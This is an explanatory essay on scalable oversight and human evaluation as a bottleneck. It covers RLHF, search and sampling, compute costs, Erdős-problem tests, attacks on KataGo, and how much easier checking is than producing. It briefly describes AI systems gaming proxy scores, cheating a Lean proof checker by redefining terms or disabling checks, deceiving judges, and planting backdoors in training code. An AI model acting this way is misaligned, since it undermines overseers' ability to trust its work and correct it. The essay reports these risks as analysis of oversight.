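# Optimisation beyond human ability, and human evaluation as the bottleneck

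## What is the claim, and which ideas does it rest on?

Computers outperform people at some tasks and not at others, partly because some results are easier to score. A program can determine who won a game of chess, but people have to judge whether a research paper is good or an economic policy is wise, because no program can determine that for certain. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that this difference will matter more as the systems improve. The resulting problem, which they call scalable oversight, is how people can supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided.

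### The argument

The claim has three steps.

1. Where a program can compute the score, and developers can afford enough compute (the calculation that goes into training a system or running it), AI systems can pass human performance.
2. On many tasks that matter, the only available score is a person's judgement.
3. Beyond human level, then, both further progress on those tasks and confidence in the results depend on human judgement, which does not improve when developers add compute.

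Games are the usual evidence for the opening premise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written largely at the AI company DeepMind, points out that Atari games come with a score and that Dota 2 and StarCraft II end with a clear winner, so researchers can see which changes to a system help. The score also lets a system find things that no human would have suggested. The paper's example is Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which turned the game in its favour. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) makes a similar point about chess, where the system may play any legal move and the trainer only has to check who won, without understanding the strategy.

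Software engineering and running a business have no such scoreboard. The objective is what the person who wants the work done intends, and a training process can measure that only indirectly. Leike (2024) gave some smaller examples in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: which of two answers from an assistant is less offensive, whether a given statement is true, and whether anyone came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Each question may have a right answer, but the trainer usually doesn't know it. At the time, Leike thought these questions were still easy enough that a developer could pay people to answer them, but he expected that to end.

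Besides the two premises, the conclusion assumes that nothing can replace a person's judgement and that this judgement cannot keep up with the work. Sometimes, though, real-world outcomes can be used to score a system. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper that questions whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety, mentions forecasting systems as something that human-level supervision does not limit, although it lists this under "dubious intuitive arguments", and a ten-year forecast cannot be scored for ten years. A system might also learn from tasks that people can judge and apply what it learned to tasks that they can't. And judging is often easier than producing, so a weaker judge may be able to evaluate a stronger producer for some time. Human evaluation is therefore the bottleneck to the extent that the assumption holds despite these possibilities, which is mostly an empirical question.

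### The vocabulary, with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problems it describes with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The same robot can also illustrate the main terms here.

Cleaning the office is an *optimisation problem* because the robot must find, among the many ways it could spend an evening there, one that scores as high as possible on a stated measure. People care about *true quality*, which Amodei and colleagues describe as how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody has a few hours for every practice run, so the designers use a *proxy score* that is quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor or whether the user seems happy on seeing the office.

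Q(x) is the true quality of a cleaning run x, and P(x) is its proxy score. People want the run with the highest Q, but training searches for the run with the highest P. Q and P may agree well enough on ordinary runs, but when the robot sweeps the mess under the rug, P rises while Q stays the same or falls.

The *judge* is whoever or whatever assigns the score, such as the office manager, a camera with a dirt-detecting program, or another AI model. In *reinforcement learning*, the score is a numerical reward that the system receives as it acts, and training adjusts the system to collect more reward. Training takes many attempts. Leike and colleagues mention weeks of playing time for a single Atari game, far more than a person could watch and rate.

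A separate model, called the *reward model*, therefore learns from the manager's ratings of a modest number of cleaning runs to predict how the manager would rate a new one. The robot trains against these predictions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the general name for training on human ratings in this way. For chatbots, people say which of several answers they prefer, and their preferences become the training signal, as Leike explained in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast.

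The robot's training can go wrong at two points. The reward model may mispredict the manager's rating, and the manager may misjudge the floor. More ratings help with the first problem. More compute allows more practice runs, which make the robot better at earning the predicted rating but don't improve the manager's judgement of the floor.

### What the bottleneck holds back

Suppose the manager can tell a dirty office from a clean one but not a good job from a superb one. Training then can't reward the robot for improving beyond "good", so the robot may stay at that level even if it could do better. Leike calls this under-elicitation, meaning that training fails to draw out an ability the model has. In this sense evaluation limits how *useful* a system becomes.

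Evaluation also limits how far anyone can trust the system. A job that looks superb may have dirt in places the manager never checks. In the interview, Leike described a similar worry about RLHF, which trains a system to avoid the mistakes that people would find. Developers want it to avoid all mistakes, including those that only the system could recognise. Both behaviours earn the same reward as long as the judges miss the difference.

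The alignment researcher Paul Christiano once gave an example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it because they don't understand it. A policy of refusing whatever nobody understands is safer, but it permanently gives up a large range of things that such systems could have done for people.

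Leike argued in the 2024 talk that solving under-elicitation would go a long way towards solving deception. Developers use models as reward models and to monitor other models, so a monitor working at full ability would miss less bad behaviour. He added that a model that puts all its ability into the task has none left for plotting. He presented this as a bold claim and invited the audience to disagree. The argument about monitors looks stronger, but it holds only if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce and the monitor is reliable. The argument about spare ability is weaker, since a model could behave well on nearly every task and misbehave only rarely. Leike raised this objection himself and replied that the model would still have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether to misbehave.

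Human judges are limited by both time and skill. If the office manager had a thousand robots in a thousand offices, the manager could easily inspect any one office but would not have time to inspect them all. This is the *limit of time*. If a single robot mixed its own cleaning fluids, the manager could inspect the desks for a month without learning whether the residue will make someone ill in ten years. This is the *limit of skill*. Leike and colleagues listed several reasons why people may be unable to judge an outcome directly. The subject may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network. It may have too many dimensions, like the internal activations of a neural network, or its effects may be delayed, like those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

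A toxicologist could judge the cleaning fluid better than the manager, so the limit of skill depends on who is judging. Researchers rely on this when they pay a more expert person for better labels and check less expert judges' work against them. Leike objected that this method does not scale, because at some point there is no better expert left to pay.

*AI Alignment (2023)*, a survey of the field, gives much the same two reasons for scalable oversight, that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that some behaviour is too complex to evaluate easily. More evaluators or spot checks help when time is short, but do little when evaluators lack the skill. In practice the two problems overlap. A good engineer may be able to verify a large codebase line by line in a year, but a company that ships every week effectively can't verify it.

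### From 2016 to 2026

In the earliest of these papers, Amodei and colleagues considered a designer who knows the right objective, or could ask a person about it, but doesn't have time to check it often. They called this problem "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body of the paper. For example, an office robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone. It could ask people in the office whether they lost anything, but it can't ask about every object. The paper's main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but must do well on all of them. It therefore has to learn which readily available signals predict the reward, and when they stop doing so. As a first experiment, the paper suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple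 control task, to see whether the system still learned nearly as quickly as when it always saw the reward.

Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, also found that year that a judge can fail even when it is cleverer than the system it is judging, because the system has information about how it made the work that the judge lacks. For example, a system asked for an original drawing might adapt an existing one. The system needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the judge would have to consider every existing picture to be sure of catching the copy.

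Christiano's answer for systems stronger than their overseers was iterated amplification, which roughly means building a capable overseer from a person and AI helpers in repeated rounds. Leike and colleagues described their 2018 proposal as an instance of it. In their proposal, people train an agent on tasks they can judge, that agent helps them judge a harder task, and the process repeats. Leike and colleagues said that success was not guaranteed, and they left open whether small errors in one round would grow in the next.

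By 2022 the emphasis had moved from limits on human time to limits on human skill. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to a task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the difficulty to the reason people use AI. They want it because it optimises tasks more efficiently than they can, but its work becomes harder to check as it grows more powerful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side. Its authors see progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. They also know of no literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output.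 If they are right, the older problem of volume has had less attention than the problem of skill that grew out of it.

Leike's 2023 talk illustrates the later definition with a graph of task difficulty against AI progress. As AI progresses, the tasks that systems can do get harder, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the first level of difficulty passes the second. His essay *What is the alignment problem?* makes the same point: "AI progress doesn't change the range of tasks that humans understand."

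The diagram is a sketch with no units or data. It puts doing a task and judging the result on one scale of difficulty, which does not suit chess, where the best play is far beyond people but anyone can see who won. The flat line describes people working alone, and Leike drew it to argue for tilting it by giving evaluators AI assistance. For instance, a model might point to a suspected bug so that a person only has to confirm it.

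In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, restated the problem in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He wrote that overseeing a system smarter than oneself is so hard because one can't obtain ground truth, the correct answer against which to check a rating. When a person can read a record of what a system did and see that something went wrong, developers can fix the fault and try again. With a smarter system, the actions may be too complex to follow and the faults too subtle to notice, which leaves developers nothing reliable to correct against. Hubinger did not think that the models of the time had reached this point. They did so much that their records sometimes took a long time to read, which made AI help very useful, but people could still understand everything in them.

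Leike, by then also at Anthropic, was more optimistic in January 2026 but identified the same gap. *Alignment is not solved* reports that models had become much better behaved over 2025, as measured by automated audits, and that simple interventions had worked well. But this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He called the case where models act in ways that people no longer understand on many tasks unsolved, and expected the work then to feel like trying to raise a score on a test that one can't look at and doesn't fully trust. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a journalist's account of the debate, Hubinger agrees with him that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how present systems will fare against it.

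Leike also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team had focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. These are difficult tasks whose results no program or short procedure can mark right or wrong. He wasn't sure why progress was slow, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to add. If he is right, the human evaluation bottleneck also hinders research on oversight, because researchers need tasks with trustworthy labels to test a method, and those are largely tasks that somebody can already judge.

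## How does more compute carry a system past human performance?

Leike's team lacked trustworthy labels for its fuzzy tasks. A machine can supply labels as often as anyone wants for chess games, code that has to run fast and formal mathematical proofs. To get better results, developers can use those labels to pick the best of many attempts, to decide what to try next, or to change the system itself.

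### Keeping the best of many attempts

In *best-of-n sampling*, a system produces n candidates, a judge scores each one, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The system stays the same. Suppose the quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the judge measures quality perfectly. Most candidates are near the average, but about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations above it, and about one in 32,000 is more than four above.

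The expected best of 10 attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For 100 attempts it is 2.5, for 1,000 it is 3.2, and for 10,000 it is 3.9. Each step takes ten times as many attempts as the one before and raises the expected best by less.

Now suppose that the best human result lies h standard deviations above the system's average. A single attempt falls short of it with probability Φ(h), the share of the bell curve that lies below h. If the attempts are independent, all n fall short with probability Φ(h)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one beats the human is 1 − Φ(h)ⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the number of attempts at which the system has even odds:

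| Human result, in standard deviations above the system's average | Attempts needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 30 |
| 3 | about 510 |
| 4 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | about 2.4 million |

A system whose typical attempt is far worse than the human's can therefore win after a few hundred tries, provided that something picks out the winning attempt. But the number of attempts needed rises steeply as the gap between the human's result and the system's average grows. The table also shows how much improving the system helps. If training raises its average by one standard deviation, a human result that was four deviations above the average is now only three above, and the number of attempts needed drops from 22,000 to 510.

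Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misinterprets a problem once tends to do so every time. Performance may also level off below the human result, however many attempts the model makes. And a judge that makes mistakes will favour the candidates it overrates.

### Tree search, self-play and reinforcement learning

A program that plays chess or Go can use *tree search* to look ahead. It tries out a move, then the possible replies, then the replies to those, and works back from the resulting positions to the most promising move. There are far too many continuations to examine them all, so AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network to guide the search. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the network takes the current position and estimates its value and a probability for each move. The probabilities steer the search towards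 plausible moves, and the value estimates mean the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. With more compute, it can examine more positions before each move.

AlphaZero also learns from its own searches. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that a network plays better with search than without it, so games between two copies that use search give the network a stronger player to learn from. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. People supply only the rules of the game, and the program can go from random moves to playing better than any human.

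Reinforcement learning does something similar for language models. A model attempts many maths or coding problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Like best-of-n sampling, this only works if the model sometimes succeeds, since training needs correct answers to reinforce. Training uses extra compute once to improve the average attempt for everyone who later uses the model, whereas sampling leaves the average unchanged and needs the extra compute again for every new problem.

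### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies selection to computer code. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, meaning a program that scores solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) both describe the loop that follows:

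1. The system takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. The system compiles each changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The highest-ranked programs that also give correct results go back into the database, and the loop starts again.

Improving a program step by step can take far fewer attempts than sampling whole programs independently. Suppose a good program needs ten separate improvements, and the model has a one in ten chance of finding each one in a given attempt. It would find all ten in the same attempt only once in ten billion attempts. But if each improvement raises the score, and the system keeps the improved program each time, finding all ten takes about 100 attempts.

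Programmers call this *hill climbing*. For it to work, a machine must be able to score partial progress as well as check the final result. Running time is a good measure because even a 5% speedup shows up in the score. A single "right" or "wrong" at the end isn't enough, unless the system can break the problem into parts and check those. The search can also get stuck on a solution that every small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. AlphaEvolve reduces this risk by maintaining a variety of programs. It can evolve several populations separately, or keep good programs of different lengths and complexities even when they don't have the highest scores.

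*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's applications. Each has a quantity that a computer can measure, such as time or wasted capacity. The approach doesn't seem to depend on one company's private technology. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and describes a good trade-off between quality and cost when the system uses models that anyone can download.

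### What a gain costs

Researchers first measured the effect of compute cleanly in board games. Jones used Hex, in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and the best matched a program that plays perfectly on boards of those sizes. Between random and perfect play, a model with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games.

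Jones pointed out that a much simpler game has the same odds. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it holds the highest one two thirds of the time. This is best-of-n sampling again, and it suggests that more compute might give a Hex program a larger pool of strategies to choose the best from. Jones said the match should be considered a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

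He also varied how far the programs searched during play. With ten times more compute in training, a program could play as well using about a fifteenth of the search compute, down to a minimum of searching a single position. He had expected search to need much less compute than training. He later suggested that the amounts differ because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

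Returns diminish in larger games too. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little in the late stages of training. It suggests that much larger networks could have reached a higher rating in the same training time, if its results for Connect Four and a similar small game also hold for Go and chess.

Language models show a similar pattern. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with charts on which accuracy in a mathematics contest rose in a straight line as compute increased. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy needed several times more compute than the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that many people were excited about such charts because they had misread them.

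In October 2025 Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 and its successor o3 that raising accuracy from about 20% to 80% takes 100 times more *inference* compute, the compute that a model uses while working on a problem. He estimated that the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more of that training, and that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

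The figure of a million is less certain than the other two. It assumes that 100 times more training improves performance as much as about 1,000 times more inference, a ratio that Ord attributed to Jones and to the research organisation Epoch AI. Jones's own result gives 15 × 15, or 225, which would reduce the million to about 50,000, and nobody knows how well results from Hex predict the behaviour of language models. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. Ord's ratio is therefore best treated as a description of two models from one company, mostly on one kind of test.

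Newer and broader measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
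|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

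The rows aren't directly comparable, since compute nearly doubled on SWE-Bench Pro but grew about 600-fold on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure also rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The HealthBench result is still striking because the huge increase in compute barely improved scores on the benchmark where answers are least clearly right or wrong. Another model grades those answers against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the grading may not have registered further improvement.

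They also tested how much feedback helps models. The models could submit as many answers as they liked, and in one condition they learned after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller figure overstates the benefit to a user without an answer key, who would have to choose one answer, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

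### Erdős's problems at $300 each

In September 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test for which both the price and the number of failures are on record. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of open problems of very uneven difficulty. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that lets a computer check every step.

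Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four solved none. If every attempt reached the $300 limit, a full run would cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

Epoch then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. This was eleven times the cost of the first run for two and a half times as many solutions, and the three extra solutions cost an average of over $65,000 each. A careful search might have done better, because the additional attempts were unsystematic and some of the money went on conjectures that Astra had already solved. The comparison is also slightly inexact because Epoch initially metered Astra at the prices of a cheaper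 model, so the failed attempts in the first run actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405.

The repeated attempts show where more sampling helps. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at prices from $47 to $271, so one attempt would have been enough. It solved two others in only one attempt out of three, so repeated attempts helped there. It made 172 attempts on 56 more and solved none. Some of those may have a small chance of success per attempt and others none, and nobody can tell which are which from the failures alone.

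At least some of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve were solvable, because others soon solved them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The increase may reflect a better model as much as a larger budget.

### Better models or more compute?

A score can rise because a model runs for longer or because a newer model is better, so a rising score doesn't by itself prove that more compute produces superhuman results. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article from Anthropic, describes a test that shows this difficulty, which the company repeats with every model it releases. Anthropic gives its AI model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.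 Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, which makes this close to an ideal task for hill climbing.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Mythos Preview's result is far past that baseline, but the baseline allows a person one working day at most, and Anthropic doesn't say what an expert could achieve in a month. It also warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that nobody should expect such a speed-up in real training.

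The rise from 3 to 52 is a difference between models. Anthropic doesn't report how much compute each run used, so we can't tell from these figures how either model would have done with a longer run. More training compute presumably accounts for part of the improvement, but better data and methods will have contributed too, and the article doesn't separate their effects.

Other evidence also suggests that much of the gain comes from the models themselves. All five models had the same budget on the Erdős problems, and only the newest solved any. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a wider range of tasks on every benchmark they analysed, and solved them more reliably on all but HealthBench. The newer models also gained less from splitting a fixed budget across ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

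Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of using AI models with the cost of having humans do the same tasks. It measured progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If models were improving mainly by thinking for longer, their cost relative to humans should have risen as their time horizons grew. Redwood found no such rise across successive frontier models. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Ord, by contrast, had concluded that there was moderate evidence of exponentially rising hourly costs. If Redwood is right, extra inference compute adds to the trend in time horizons but doesn't explain it.

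Compute still matters. In the bell-curve example, improving the model by one standard deviation cut the sampling needed by a factor of 43, and developers can pay for both a better model and more samples. But a developer who has only last year's model can't count on matching this year's by running the old one for longer.

### How easily does it happen?

When a capable model has a good automatic score to optimise, passing human performance can be almost routine. Anthropic's speed test needed only a model that kept trying, a clock and a set of checks, with no new idea about how to make code faster. Getting a capable model and a good score can be hard.

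Someone first has to write the score that the system optimises. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw the results. Human judgement had moved to the beginning of the process, where the experts decided what to measure.

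The score must also be hard to cheat, because a system that searches widely will find the gaps in it. A Lean proof is about as safe as a score can be, and few tasks outside mathematics allow such a strict check. Even so, Adamczewski and Bloom list six kinds of attack that their set-up had to block. For instance, a submission might redefine a word in the conjecture to make the statement trivially true, or switch off part of the proof checker. They therefore run the final check against their own copy of the conjecture, in a separate machine environment that the model can't reach.

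A check that is easy to run may still require a lot of work from the system. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved. The ordinary written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model can therefore solve a problem and still run out of money before it produces a proof the checker accepts.

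More compute can easily carry a system past human performance only on a narrow class of tasks, where a fast and robust score rises with small improvements and the model already produces some good candidates. For the hardest of Erdős's problems, the score is excellent, but good candidates are rare and progress takes a lot of compute. Much medical or managerial work lacks a score.

### Better on average, and still beatable

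A system that has passed human performance has usually done so on average. Game programs get an Elo rating, which predicts how often one player will beat another. Jones notes that these ratings assume that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors and Go both violate this assumption.

KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is much stronger than any professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late. The method was simple enough that a strong amateur on the team learned to beat top programs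 with it, without a computer's help.

KataGo kept this weakness because it had trained against copies of itself, which shared the weakness and so never exploited it. The score was not at fault, since the rules of Go had correctly decided every training game. More search made the attack less effective but did not remove the weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a network with a different architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same ring.

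## When is judging a result easier than producing it?

Finding a proof with GPT-6 Astra cost up to a few hundred dollars, and a program could then check the proof without human help. Computer scientists have a precise way of describing problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find, but it covers fewer tasks than people sometimes assume.

### Problems whose solutions are quick to check

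Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference.

Computer scientists group problems of this kind into a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a program can check quickly. In symbols, there is a fast checking program V such that

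the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a short certificate c for which V(x, c) accepts.

"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of x, and "short" means that the length of c is limited in the same way. A computer could in principle find a certificate by trying every possibility, but there are 2³⁰⁰ strings of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some problems in NP have much faster methods, but most computer scientists believe that others don't. Nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

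### The shortest tour

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours. If someone claims to have a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres, anyone can check by adding up 20 distances.

Adding up the distances in a tour isn't enough to show that no shorter tour exists, because that claim is also about all the other tours. Nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would prove every true claim of this kind, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

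In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (2009), David Applegate and colleagues proved that a tour 142,382,641 units long was the shortest possible. The "cities" were points that a laser had to visit in making a computer chip. A computer can add up the tour's 85,900 distances in well under a second. Keld Helsgaun, a co-author, had found the tour with a program that searches for good tours but can't determine whether a shorter one exists. Proving that none does took a different program about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

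That program finds a lower bound on the length of the tours without examining them one by one. It first drops some of the rules about what counts as a tour. The best solution to this easier problem is at most as long as the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. The program then adds rules back to raise the bound. When this stops working, it splits the problem into cases, such as the tours that use a certain connection and the tours that don't, and finds a bound for each. All the lengths are whole numbers, so once every case has a bound above 142,382,640, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

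Applegate and colleagues published the data from this proof with a program that checks it, so others don't have to trust the original software or repeat its search. People can check some claims about every case if someone supplies a proof. Producing this proof took far more work than finding the tour.

### "It works" and "nothing is wrong with it"

The same difference appears outside mathematics. The claim that something works is often about one case, which a person can try. To claim that nothing better exists, or that there is no hidden flaw, is to make a claim about every case, and any number of successful trials may miss an exception.

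In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) classes checking that code passes a specific test as easy, and checking that it fulfils a specification as hard. A test runs the code on one input, while a specification describes what the code should do on every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10²² years. Programmers therefore test some inputs and reason about the rest, and their reasoning can be wrong.

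Judging results may be easy enough for a system to keep improving but still too hard for anyone to know that the system is safe. To make a system more useful, developers often only need to tell whether one result is better than the last, which is all that best-of-n sampling and AlphaEvolve require. To trust a system with something dangerous, however, they need to know that it has no serious hidden flaw.

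### Leike's case, field by field

Leike made the best-known argument that judging is generally easier in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay he wrote while at OpenAI. He began with P ≠ NP and then gave examples from everyday life.

He argued that any sport worth watching must be easier to judge than to play, because most spectators need to see who is ahead, and playing well has to be hard enough for the best players to stand out. Similarly, people can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, even on vague qualities such as how nice each is to hold. Companies spend much less time assessing their employees than the employees spend working. If the assessments contained no information, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped them would do better.

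These examples reflect a selection effect. People don't watch games they can't follow, and they prefer to buy things and hire for jobs whose results they can assess. Wentworth, an alignment researcher and Leike's main opponent on this question, has objected that people disproportionately outsource problems whose results are easy to check. Leike's own example of nutritional supplements supports this objection. Testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can't reliably judge them, and many supplements lack the promised benefits or ingredients.

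Leike's evidence from peer review is more useful because it includes numbers and because research is hard to judge. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees review the same papers independently. Leike estimated that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet he reported that the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. He called this incredibly high, and compared it with the 70–80% agreement between people who rated the outputs of OpenAI's models.

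Much of the 77% agreement could have arisen by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), mostly on rejections. The actual committees disagreed on 23 papers in every 100. If those disagreements were evenly split, the first committee accepted 25 papers, of which the second rejected about 11.5. By this estimate, nearly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. The reviews were informative for the time they took, as Leike said, but a single acceptance was weak evidence of quality. Even when the committees agreed, both could have been wrong. Leike limited his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and left open whether such papers advance human knowledge.

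He also gave cases where producing is easier than judging. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, or hash it, which means turning it into scrambled data that nobody can practically turn back. It is very hard to tell from the scrambled data alone that it came from a picture of a dog. But if the producer also provides the picture, a checker can hash it again and compare the results. How hard a result is to judge can therefore depend on the evidence that comes with it.

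One of Leike's two caveats was that work designed to deceive the judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He gave the hypothetical example of a malicious AI system that plants a backdoor (a hidden way to make a model misbehave) just by controlling the random numbers used to train the model. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the flaw in the training code.

The other caveat is about code that may be unsafe to run. Programmers usually judge code partly by running it. If they suspect that it could break out of its test environment, they have to review it first, and rewriting it from scratch might be less work than finding the flaw. Leike mentioned Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do a particular forbidden thing. But the theorem applies to a checker that must judge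 every program correctly, and a cautious reviewer can reject any program that is too hard to follow.

### When people don't know what to look for

John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, attributes most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to their different views on how easy it is to check a result. He uses the things he has bought for his house as evidence. He expects that if he researched one at random in depth, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a carpet, he would find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and that a better version would have been worth the extra cost. Because buyers don't notice such faults, companies have little reason to fix them.

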